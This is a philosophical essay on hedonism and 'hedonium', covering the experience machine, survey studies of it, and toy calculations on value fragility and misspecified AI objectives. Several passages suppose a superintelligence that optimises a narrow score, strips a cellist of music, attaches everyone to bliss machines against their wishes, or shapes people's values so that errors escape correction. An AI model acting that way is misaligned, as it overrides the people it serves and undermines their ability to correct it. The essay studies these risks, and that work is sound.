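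J. M. E. McTaggart was not a hedonist, but he made a similar comparison in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million-year life rich in knowledge, love and pleasure with a life he called oyster-like, which has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be worth more if it went on for long enough. For example, if the rich life is worth 1,000 units a year, its total value is a billion units, which an oyster-like life worth a thousandth of a unit a year would exceed after a trillion years. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but saw no good reason to agree with them. Hedonists can add that nobody has reliable intuitions about the value of a trillion years of anything.

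On this view, the best use of energy is whatever yields the most pleasure per watt, so hedonium need not be the intense ecstasy people sometimes picture. If faint pleasures take very little energy to produce, the best future could consist entirely of an enormous number of slightly contented, oyster-like minds.

Crisp's own example comes from his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill. A soul waiting in heaven can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at 77, or the life of an oyster whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

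In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp argues that a hedonist can still choose Haydn's life over the oyster's. A woman who has enjoyed both a cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* might judge that no amount of lemonade could be as enjoyable as the novel. If so, Haydn's 77 years may contain more enjoyment than any number of years as an oyster. But Crisp then supposes that the angel alters the soul's desires, so that it would want the oyster's pleasures far more than Haydn's. He thinks the hedonist must then accept that the oyster's life would be better, and can only try to explain why this sounds wrong.

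Heathwood, in a review of Crisp's later book *Reasons and the Good*, finds even the first reply close to inconceivable. It implies that all the great meals, massages and heroin highs anyone has ever had contain less enjoyment than one person gets from hearing a Mark Twain quotation. Readers may well judge that the novel matters more than any amount of lemonade without judging it more enjoyable, but a hedonist isn't supposed to measure value by anything except enjoyment. Heathwood adds that Crisp's reply doesn't address monotony. Someone could enjoy the same witty line of Austen's for thousands of years, and few people would swap Haydn's life for that. For the same reason, the reply wouldn't prevent hedonium, which would then consist of the repeated enjoyment of a few perfect sentences instead of warm baths.

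### People as containers

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan complained that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, caring about the sweet or bitter liquid inside and about the cup only because it holds some. Hedonium seems to support his complaint, because if it produced more pleasure than people do from the same resources, the utilitarian view would allow replacing people with it.

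In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, distinguishes two versions of it. Utility fundamentalism holds that happiness is what matters, and that individuals matter as places where it occurs. Welfarism, which Chappell recommends, holds that individuals matter, and that their happiness matters because it is good for them. Suppose a swimmer can save only one of two drowning strangers, and total happiness will be the same whichever she saves. If only the total matters, she has no more reason to feel torn than someone choosing between two identical banknotes, but if each stranger matters, she has good reason to feel torn.

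Welfarists can still add up benefits, and may accept that large gains for many individuals outweigh the loss of one. But they have to say who gains, and a brief moment of bliss with no past or future may not count as an individual who can benefit. A hedonist will answer that something feels the bliss, and that a human life is only a long series of such moments. On Parfit's view of persons, it seems slightly arbitrary to require such a series before anyone can benefit.

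One could instead stipulate that pleasure counts only as part of a life. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* welcomes this but notes a drawback. If being part of a life makes such a difference, then something about lives probably matters besides the pleasure in them, and depending on what that is, the pleasures of some animals may no longer count. The essay compares pleasure to GDP. Someone who values GDP only as long as it tracks people's welfare does not fundamentally care about GDP.

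### What exactly would the engineers maximise?

Anyone building hedonium would have to define pleasure, and hedonists disagree about that as well. The simplest answer is that pleasure is one particular feeling, but sunbathing, finishing a crossword and watching a good play seem to have no sensation in common. Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like the volume of a sound, which isn't a separate noise but lets us rank a bell and a car horn on one scale. Nelson (2020), in a dissertation on hedonism, defends the strict view that all pleasures feel fundamentally alike and that a life's welfare is its pleasures minus its pains.

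Rawlette cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated very different pleasures and discomforts on a common scale and then tended to make the choices with the highest total. There is also biological evidence that different kinds of suffering have something in common. Opiates that relieve the unpleasantness of physical pain also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. This evidence makes a shared quality more plausible, but the ratings don't establish one, because people can also say how much they would pay for a painting or a haircut without the two feeling alike.

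The main alternative is that an experience is pleasant because the person likes or wants it while having it. Crisp defended a view of this kind in a 2003 version of *Hedonism reconsidered*, but by the time he published the paper in 2006, he had switched to the view that pleasantness belongs to the feeling itself. On his later account, experiences can be enjoyable in different ways, much as red and blue are different ways of being coloured. Heathwood replies with the example of a professional wine taster. After the hundredth sip she no longer enjoys the wine, but she can still identify it, so presumably it tastes as it did before and only her attitude has changed.

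The answer matters greatly for hedonium. If pleasure is a feeling, the engineers must find and produce that feeling. If it is any experience that its subject wants to be having, they can pick the sensation that takes the fewest resources to produce and attach the strongest possible desire for it. That would be Offer C on the largest scale, with most of the carver removed. If pleasure is neither, there may be nothing to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bleak argument that combines hedonism with the claim that pleasure and pain don't exist, and concludes that nothing matters.

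Even if pleasure is a single feeling, nobody knows how much of a mind it requires. Pearce told Raal that a universe of tiny, separate specks of pleasure would be very different from one of large, unified blissful minds. He also doubts that ordinary digital computers could join such specks into one experience. If he is right and hedonium needs unified minds, a superintelligence that filled the galaxy with software meant to feel bliss would create nothing of value, even by hedonist standards.

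### Wanting without liking

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments, rats did so until they collapsed. The regions became known as pleasure centres because people assumed that the current felt wonderful, but Pearce remarked to Raal that "desire centers" is probably a better name.

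The neuroscientist Kent Berridge concluded from experiments on rodents that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and he used these reactions to measure liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they still licked their lips as usual when sugar was put in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food without seeming to like it any more than other mice did. Wanting and liking normally go together, but electrical stimulation of the brain or a drug can produce intense wanting without liking.

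Human cases fit this picture reasonably well. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath described patient B-19, a young man in whose brain he had implanted electrodes, partly to try to change his homosexuality. The man pressed the button that delivered the current more than a thousand times in a session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath wrote of overwhelming euphoria, but Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later noted that the stimulation mostly made the man want more stimulation and sex, and doubted that it gave him much pleasure. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986), by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, describes a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain. She used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, though the stimulation also brought attacks of anxiety. A few patients can't settle the matter, but a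 person's determination to keep a current switched on is poor evidence that she enjoys it.

None of this refutes hedonism. Berridge's group also found small areas of the rat brain where opioid-like drugs increase the lip-licking, so liking may well be real and something scientists can locate and strengthen. But anyone designing hedonium could easily maximise the wrong thing. An engineer who chose the design that worked hardest for more stimulation might fill galaxies with craving rather than pleasure. Researchers can check for pleasure by watching a rat's face or asking a patient how she feels, but an efficient design would have neither a face nor speech, because both use energy.

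## Why do critics say that maximising pleasure destroys what people value?

Even if engineers could tell liking from wanting and reliably produce real pleasure, many people would object to a world made of it. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery to replace the real thing soon. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. When Stock said they would be far more fun than doing the actual science, Yudkowsky replied that this might well be true, so he would make sure never to take one.

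The two men agreed about what the pill would do. Yudkowsky accepts that it might feel better than research, so he thinks his refusal to take it shows that he values the discovery as well as the feeling. The feeling still matters to him, so a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures nobody ever saw would have no value for him as an end. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it.

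People usually enjoy getting what they want, but Yudkowsky argues that enjoyment needn't be their only reason for wanting it, because an action can have several good results. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he values losing the headache for its own sake and also because he can get on with the post. Anyone who reduces all value to happiness has to show that nothing else ever counts in any decision, so one clear exception would refute the view.

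Whether the pill is such an exception depends on why he refuses it. He must imagine a pill that really works, with no hangover or addiction. He must also set aside the people who would benefit from real discoveries, because their benefit would give a hedonist a reason to refuse too. To conclude that discovery is good for him, he must also assume that what people want on reflection is some guide to what is good for them.

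### Habit, fear and failures of imagination

A commenter called Toby, who accepted hedonism, questioned this last assumption. He distinguished his view from psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately aim only at their own happiness, which he thought was false. Yudkowsky clearly aims at other things, but happiness might still be all that makes his life go well. In that case, he could fight to avoid the pill and yet have a better life if someone slipped it into his drink. Toby thought it useful that people have other aims, because helping a lover out of love brings more happiness than helping them for the sake of one's own happiness.

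This position is consistent, but a hedonist who takes it has to support it with something other than what people want. Toby thought that nothing can improve a person's life without affecting her mental states. He also suspected that people who say they would want art or knowledge without any happiness have failed to imagine the happiness being absent.

People may also imagine the pill's effects wrongly. A researcher considering it may picture herself looking for her discovery the next morning and finding an empty notebook. Another reader similarly doubted that such a pill could work, because the person taking it would look for their accomplishment and find nothing. But people on drugs or half asleep do sometimes feel certain that they have discovered something important, and only realise their mistake when they read what they wrote down. A perfect pill would presumably also prevent the later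 disappointment.

Habit and fear probably explain some refusals as well. Scientists spend years learning to be ashamed of results that aren't real, and most people know that taking drugs for bliss tends to end badly. These explanations are less convincing for Yudkowsky's other examples. He wouldn't enter a holodeck, a perfect simulated world, even if he could take a pill to forget he had entered it. He would also be disturbed if other people fell in love with mindless characters in one and never found out. He isn't trying to avoid an unpleasant surprise for himself in either case. His reactions might still be mistaken, but a hedonist needs a reason for saying so other than their conflict with hedonism.

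### More than one thing worth having

Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values for their own sake. Complexity of value is the more general claim that what people care about can't be reduced to one simple quantity. One test is to imagine two equally pleasant lives that differ in only one other respect.

People can lose something they value without losing any pleasure. On the holodeck they lose love, if we suppose that a mindless character is as delightful as a real wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine* retells Shelly Kagan's 1994 example about truth, in which a businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version he feels exactly the same, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. A cellist would lose achievement if a hidden motor in her bow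 arm made her play the suites perfectly while she believed she did it herself. She would lose novelty if, instead of living ten different happy years, she lived the best of them ten times and forgot it each December. As for freedom, Yudkowsky cares whether people reached a happy future by their own efforts, and would think less of it if someone had secretly arranged everything, even if they never knew.

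Most people probably prefer one life to the other in at least some of these pairs. But the husband, the businessman and the cellist all believe something false, so their examples may all show the same thing, that people want contact with reality. Stock's pill also supports only one value besides pleasure, while Yudkowsky lists many. One such value is enough for the case against maximising pleasure alone, but the number matters to anyone who has to write the list down for an AI.

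### What happens to a good that nobody scores

A small calculation shows why a maximiser would give up the other things. Suppose an AI plans the cellist's 100 waking hours in a week. She can spend x hours having her brain's pleasure centres stimulated and y hours playing, where x + y = 100. Each extra hour of either adds less than the one before, so let her pleasure be √x and the value of her music √y. Assume for now that playing gives her no pleasure.

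| What the AI scores | Stimulation (hours) | Playing (hours) | Pleasure | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure plus music | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Pleasure only | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the AI scores only pleasure, it takes away even her last hour at the cello. This raises her pleasure by √100 − √99, or about 0.05, and lowers her music from 1 to 0. The AI would do the same for a gain of 0.0001. It stops her playing only because playing takes time that could go to stimulation, and music adds nothing to its score. Giving her more time doesn't help, because with 1,000 hours it would choose 1,000 hours of stimulation.

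Of course, people usually enjoy the things they value. Suppose that playing also gives her pleasure, half as much as stimulation does for the same number of hours. Her total pleasure is now

P = √x + ½√y

The total is highest when an extra hour of either activity adds the same amount, which happens when she spends a quarter as much time playing as on stimulation. The AI therefore gives her 80 hours of stimulation and 20 of playing, for a total of about 11.2. This may be why pursuing enjoyment seems fairly harmless in ordinary life, where most enjoyment comes from friends, work and music.

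Now add a pill like Stock's. An hour on the pill gives her the same joy of playing as two hours with the cello. If she spends z hours on it,

P = √x + ½√(y + 2z)

and x + y + z = 100. Every hour of playing would now produce more pleasure as an hour on the pill, so the AI sets y to zero. The best week has about 67 hours of stimulation and 33 on the pill, and the total rises to about 12.2. Playing had survived only because it was the cheapest source of a particular joy, and better technology removed that protection.

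A hedonist can accept this whole calculation and still say that the last week is the best one. The calculation shows what a maximiser would do, but not that music matters. The same problem can arise when an AI maximises something other than pleasure. An AI that scored only her music would keep her playing for 100 hours, however miserable she became.

### Simple goals with complicated effects

The claim that people have complex values does not imply that a simple goal must lead to a simple world. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of itself, a very simple criterion, yet it has produced orchids, courtship and cellists.

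LessWrong readers debated this in the case of a superintelligence whose only goal is to fill the universe with orgasmium, another name for hedonium. One reader argued that such a system would produce enormous complexity unless it died or was crippled. It would presumably have to mine planets, design probes and prepare for rivals, so the universe would contain much besides orgasmium.

Another reader asked him to imagine a magic button that does the whole job at once. The button would achieve the same goal without mines or probes, so the complexity must come from the difficulty of achieving that goal. The same reader doubted that most people value such complexity for its own sake. They care about conscious minds and the societies those minds form, and an unconscious factory, however intricate, is no substitute. The first reader called the button a wild fantasy, but it seems a fair way to separate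 the system's goal from the means of reaching it, and the complexity of those means should be little comfort to someone who hopes for a rich and varied future.

Complicated values can also produce a simple result, as when six fussy friends order a plain pizza because it is the only thing they will all eat. So the complexity of a world is weak evidence of how complex the goals that produced it are.

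### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick had made an argument much like Yudkowsky's in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and returned to it in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the later version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer people a machine that can give them any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. People choose their experiences in advance, with help from a library based on biographies and improved by novelists. Once inside, they forget that they are in a machine. Everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after the others. Nozick asked whether people would enter for life, instead of programming two years at a time as in the earlier version.

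Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. One reason he gave was that people want to be a certain sort of person. He thought there would be no answer to whether someone who had long been floating in a tank was brave or kind. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* connects this with the objective list theory.

Some philosophers suspect that the machine couldn't provide the promised experiences without destroying its user. Christopher Belshaw pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust would find this odd, so the machine would have to alter much more than her memory of the offer. The cellist knows how she played yesterday, so making her believe that she now plays the suites perfectly may require changing so much of her that she has reason to fear for her survival. The Internet Encyclopedia treats this objection as a refusal to accept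 the thought experiment, because Nozick evidently meant the user to survive.

Even if everyone refused, it wouldn't follow that contact with reality is good for people. Most people want money, but that doesn't make money good in itself. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out and rejects a more careful argument, that the best explanation of the refusals is that reality matters to people for its own sake. A defender of Nozick can then add that the best explanation of why it matters to them is that it really is valuable. Surveys can't test this second claim, but they can show whether people refuse and give some evidence about why.

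### Why people say no

In August 2012, the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven stories about experience machines. He reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version (84%) preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students didn't differ significantly in their answers.

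Weijers also asked for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. If we leave them out, about 44 of the 79 still refused, a much smaller majority. A further tenth called the machine scary or unnatural, which suggested to Weijers that they had overactive imaginations. The encyclopedia calls this unfair because Nozick himself disliked the machine partly for being artificial.

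Philosophers also have trouble following the instructions. In a study published online in 2018, Guido Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. One philosopher explained, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the story had set such duties aside. The philosophers' answers to different versions were also only slightly more consistent than everyone else's. These mistakes don't prove that reality is worthless, but they make it hard to dismiss the surveys because ordinary people lack philosophical training.

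### Asking people who are already inside

People often prefer things to stay as they are, even when a change would be better for them. Psychologists call this status quo bias. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes a classic experiment in which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to choose between investments. People were more likely to pick an option if the researchers presented it as the existing arrangement. Nozick's readers believe they are living in reality, so entering the machine would mean giving up the life they already have.

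In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He told American students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. Each group of 24 students read a different description of the real life that awaited them. Among those told they would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay in the machine, compared with 50% of those told they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another group, told only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59% wanted to stay.

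The prison result is the most dramatic but the least useful, because a hedonist and someone who values reality can both have good reasons to avoid prison. The encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose reality in De Brigard's test but doesn't mention the prison, which makes the effect of reversing the story look larger than it was. The Monaco result is more interesting, because anyone who wanted pleasure, reality or both should have left the machine for Monaco, yet half the students stayed. They seem to have cared about keeping the life they had. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) still uses the reversed story against Nozick, and also suggests that people may refuse the machine because they dislike taking risks.

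Basil Smith replied in 2011 that wanting to keep one's life isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who left the machine would lose her friends and her home, at least as she had known them, and have to start again. When Smith tested a similar story that stressed this fresh start, 71% chose to stay. If the cellist turned down Monaco because her daughter wouldn't be there, few people would call her irrational. But the daughter in the story is part of a simulation, so this reply doesn't support Nozick either. It suggests people may care more about continuing a relationship they have experienced than about whether it was ever real.

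### Boris's choice

Weijers tried to write a version of Nozick's story in which neither option had the advantage of being the status quo. His students read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and won't remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it in Nozick's story.

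In a set of slides, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers divides the shift between the two stories into three parts:

| Change to the story | Rise in the share choosing the machine (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant worries | 16 |
| Choosing for a stranger | 12 |
| Giving the stranger a life split evenly between machine and reality | 12 |
| Total | 40 |

Only the last change deals purely with the status quo, and it accounts for 12 of the 40 points, or 30%. Choosing for a stranger probably reduces status quo bias too, because the reader's own life is no longer at stake. If all of that effect is status quo bias, the share rises to 60%. These figures are rough, since Weijers made the changes in one order and another might have divided the total differently. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tentatively put the bias at 25% and wondered whether most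 or all of it was about keeping relationships.

Even when Boris's history was evenly balanced, about 45% of the students chose reality for him, though the machine would be vastly more enjoyable. If they had all been hedonists who followed the instructions, none should have chosen reality. Rowland argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that the majority who chose the machine needn't have been hedonists either. They may have thought that reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure is better. Almost anyone might say this about a person whose real life was constantly painful.

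To separate the two views, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Respondents couldn't answer that both lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 said, when explaining their answer, that it made no difference.

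This evidence that reality matters is weaker than it looks, because of what critics call the freebie problem. When the pleasure is equal, people give up nothing by choosing reality. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only pleasure is good for people, and thinks there is a 1% chance that reality is worth 10 units more. Reality then has an expected advantage of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units, so even she should choose it. Rowland's result shows that hardly anyone is completely certain reality is worthless. Boris's original choice is a better measure of how much people would give up for reality, and they divide almost evenly on that choice.

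### Real people, real feelings

Later experiments suggest that "reality" covers several things that people value differently. Weijers gave 140 American adults a new version of Nozick's story, in which the machine would simulate improved versions of their favourite people. This time 42% thought they should enter. He asked another 101 to imagine that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, so they would never meet again whether or not they entered one themselves. Of this group, 68% thought they should enter. Weijers concluded that reality matters less to people than their relationships do. That fits his results reasonably well, though 32% still wanted to stay in a world without anyone they loved. The slides don't show whether they wanted reality itself, their homes or a chance to make new friends.

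He also looked for traits that predicted the answers, and found that people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed tended to be more willing to enter. He warned that some of these links may be due to chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for their number. Still, it would not be surprising if unhappy people found the machine more attractive.

In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven compared the machine with less disruptive offers. They found that 29% of participants accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. The pill is closer to Offer B because it is less outlandish than a tank and would leave people able to see the world and talk to real friends. Many people who would refuse the machine may be willing to feel better if they can stay in the real world.

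The surveys weaken Nozick's argument considerably but don't reverse it. The 84% figure reflects misunderstanding and attachment to familiar people as well as a concern for reality. But nearly half the students picked reality for Boris even though it meant giving up a lot of pleasure, and they had no familiar life of their own to protect. That makes hedonism a minority view of what people want, though it falls far short of establishing that everyone is better off in reality.

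### Content by her own new standards

Suppose the cellist accepts an upgrade that makes her want only pleasure, and she then gets as much of it as she can experience. By her new standards she has lost nothing. She would plan her week exactly as the pleasure-only AI did, and if she remembered Bach, she would see his music as a slow way of feeling good. A desire theorist can't easily say she is worse off, because when all of a person's desires are about her own mental states, her welfare depends only on those states under desire theory, just as it does under hedonism. To find a loss, the theorist would have to count the ambitions she had before the upgrade.

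Critics reply that her contentment tells us nothing about whether the upgrade was good for her. Let p be the probability, before the operation, that it will benefit her. If she is certain to be content afterwards whether or not it does, then learning that she is content leaves the probability at

p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

The table-leg carver of Offer C would be just as sincerely satisfied.

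A hedonist will say that this wrongly treats her contentment as evidence that her life is going well. If the contentment feels good, it is itself what makes her life go well, and the happy carver is doing well too. This seems to be the main disagreement between the two sides, and no survey of upgraded people could settle it, since both expect her to report that she is delighted.

Critics also cannot just point out that the cellist's former self would have been horrified, because a murderer might be just as horrified at becoming gentle. They also need to claim that music and discovery are worth wanting, regardless of who wanted them first. The examples of the businessman and the holodeck somewhat support this claim, though a determined hedonist can reject each of them.

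In 2021, Inglis published the closest experiment to a world of hedonium, a survey of people at a Chinese university. She described a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated world, and a future in which every sentient being is attached to one. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Some of the others may have found the idea of heroin disgusting, or assumed that the machine would be boring, though boredom is impossible in it. But if a superintelligence attached everyone anyway, approval would rise to practically 100% without anyone having heard a new argument. Patients who dread an operation are often glad of it afterwards too, but usually because they can walk or see again, which they already wanted when they were afraid.

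## How much is lost if one part of human value is missing, and can the future be shared?

The builders of a superintelligence could agree with the critics of hedonism, give it a long list of things to promote, including friendship, music and discovery, and still leave something out. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a single omission could eliminate nearly everything of value, and he gave three examples.

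A mind with almost every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about having the right feelings, but not about whether they matched anything real, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about experience might keep making real ones with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't certain this last future is possible, because consciousness still confused him.

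Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission is this serious, and a future without liquorice would presumably be fine. But he doesn't expect a superintelligence to notice and correct a serious one. He argues that an intelligent mind need not feel boredom, because an efficient agent explores only for as long as it is likely to find something better, and then sticks with the best thing it has found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way.

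### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that value is this fragile in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). Yudkowsky's examples leave a value out entirely, which she compared to forgetting that faces have nostrils. Programs that learn from photographs produce much better faces than programs that follow a written description, so an AI that learned about flourishing from many examples would probably make smaller mistakes too. Carlsmith agrees that leaving a value out entirely is a rather special way of being slightly wrong.

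Take the cellist's 100-hour week again, with x hours of stimulation and y hours of playing. Suppose the right score is pleasure plus music, √x + √y, but the AI maximises √x + w√y, where w is the weight it gives to music.

| Weight the AI gives to music (w) | Stimulation (hours) | Playing (hours) | Right score for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 39 | 14.06 |
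| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0 (left out) | 100 | 0 | 10 |

If an AI undervalues music by a fifth, less than 1% of the value is lost, because the first few hours at the cello add the most and the AI still lets her have some. Leaving music out entirely loses 29%, which is bad but far from a total loss. Anyone who thinks that one omission ruins the future must believe that the parts of value combine in some way other than addition.

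Learned values could still go badly wrong. Playing well and feeling that one has played well usually go together, so examples from ordinary life may not teach an AI which of them counts. The difference matters once the AI can make Stock's pill. Carlsmith discusses a general form of this argument, known as extremal Goodhart. Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree closely about familiar options but disagree wildly about extreme ones, and a powerful optimiser searches among the extreme ones. If a top mark on the wrong score is no evidence of a good mark on the right one, the result should be no better than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith thinks this argument is too quick, because someone still has to explain when and why the two scores stop agreeing.

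Image recognition offers some evidence that they can. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for pictures that a trained network would label with high confidence. They found images that look like static or wavy lines to people, but that the network labeled as robins or cheetahs with more than 99% confidence. A program that draws faces is built to produce typical ones, whereas the researchers were searching for the highest score. Grace's comparison is therefore reassuring about an AI that imitates good examples, but much less so about one that maximizes its score.

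She also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If its influence grows gradually, people may be able to correct its mistakes faster than they take hold. Corporations and political contests already pursue aims that most people don't share, and laws and social pressure restrain them. This argument is good for a slow transition but weaker for a singularity, which is rapid by definition. An AI that influences people's values may also influence whether they see anything to correct.

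Carlsmith also worries that the extremal Goodhart argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standards, those friends are like the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Even hedonists might disagree about the ideal pleasure, some wanting hedonium-1 and others hedonium-2. If every small difference is fatal, each person should trust only herself, and only as she is today, because tomorrow she might read a book that changes her. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks plenty of people would produce a far better future than paperclips, and that much of the worry comes from imagining anyone with unchecked control over everything.

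### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They treat a future's value as the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would then be poor because it lacks diversity, and so would a future of happy, diverse drones because they lack freedom.

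Suppose ten factors each have a score from 0 to 1. The table compares the product of the scores with their average, which is their sum divided by ten.

| Scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A future that does fairly well at everything is fairly good if we add the factors together, but it loses nearly nine-tenths of its possible value if we multiply them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and a eutopia if it has at least 90%. If we multiply ten equal factors and the best future scores 1, each factor would have to reach about 0.93 for a mostly great future and 0.99 for a eutopia.

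They also try a version in which each factor is equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that beats three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% has a value of 0.48. So a future in the top quarter may have only about 7% of the value of one near the top.

This affects what people should work on. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that a typical surviving future is 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views, but that improving good futures may be much harder than preventing disasters.

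The case for multiplying rests largely on examples. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone with good health, friends and money who suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. Her life may be much closer to an average life than to the best ones, although only one thing is wrong with it. This seems right, but few people would say that such a life has no value, so the factors probably partly make up for each other. The result also depends on how finely we divide the factors. If freedom scores 0.8 as one factor but we split it into freedom of speech and freedom of movement, each at 0.8, its contribution falls to 0.64 even though nothing in the world has changed.

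A more basic criticism is that the model can't represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers can't be negative. Allowing negative scores doesn't help much. If happiness and freedom are both at −0.5, their product is +0.25, so a world of misery and slavery comes out as moderately good. If only happiness can be negative, a world of torture where nobody has any freedom scores −1 × 0 = 0, the same as an empty one. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for negative futures elsewhere in their essay, so this is a limit of the toy model rather than of their whole position.

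### One galaxy or twenty billion

People also disagree about how much the size of a future matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system, free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little animal suffering. Many readers will think this future is nearly as good as any could be.

Unbounded theories of value set no upper limit on how good a future can be. On the most plausible of these, the linear ones, doubling the number of galaxies full of equally good lives doubles the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

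Now compare a guarantee of the common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future and otherwise leads to extinction. On the linear theory, the gamble is worth about 0.00001. Even if the utopia filled the whole Milky Way, it would be worth at most

1 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.00000000005

so the gamble is about 200,000 times better. Hardly anyone would want a government to take it. This is one of the main reasons for preferring a bounded theory, on which value approaches a ceiling. If the common-sense utopia is already 80% of the way to the ceiling, it scores 0.8, and the gamble is still worth at most 0.00001.

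Whether a bounded theory makes a great future easy to reach depends on how the theory treats bad things. Suppose goods and bads have separate ceilings of the same size, and one solar system of good lives gets halfway to the ceiling for goods. Then one solar system of equally intense misery gets halfway to the ceiling for bads. With about 100 billion stars in each galaxy, 20 billion galaxies contain about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If the ceiling for goods is 1, a civilisation that filled all of these systems with happiness except for one miserable system could score at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

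The theory could instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, and then one miserable system would hardly matter. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, adding a single pleasant solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible too. They conclude that most reasonable theories make a mostly great future hard to reach, though each has a different strict requirement.

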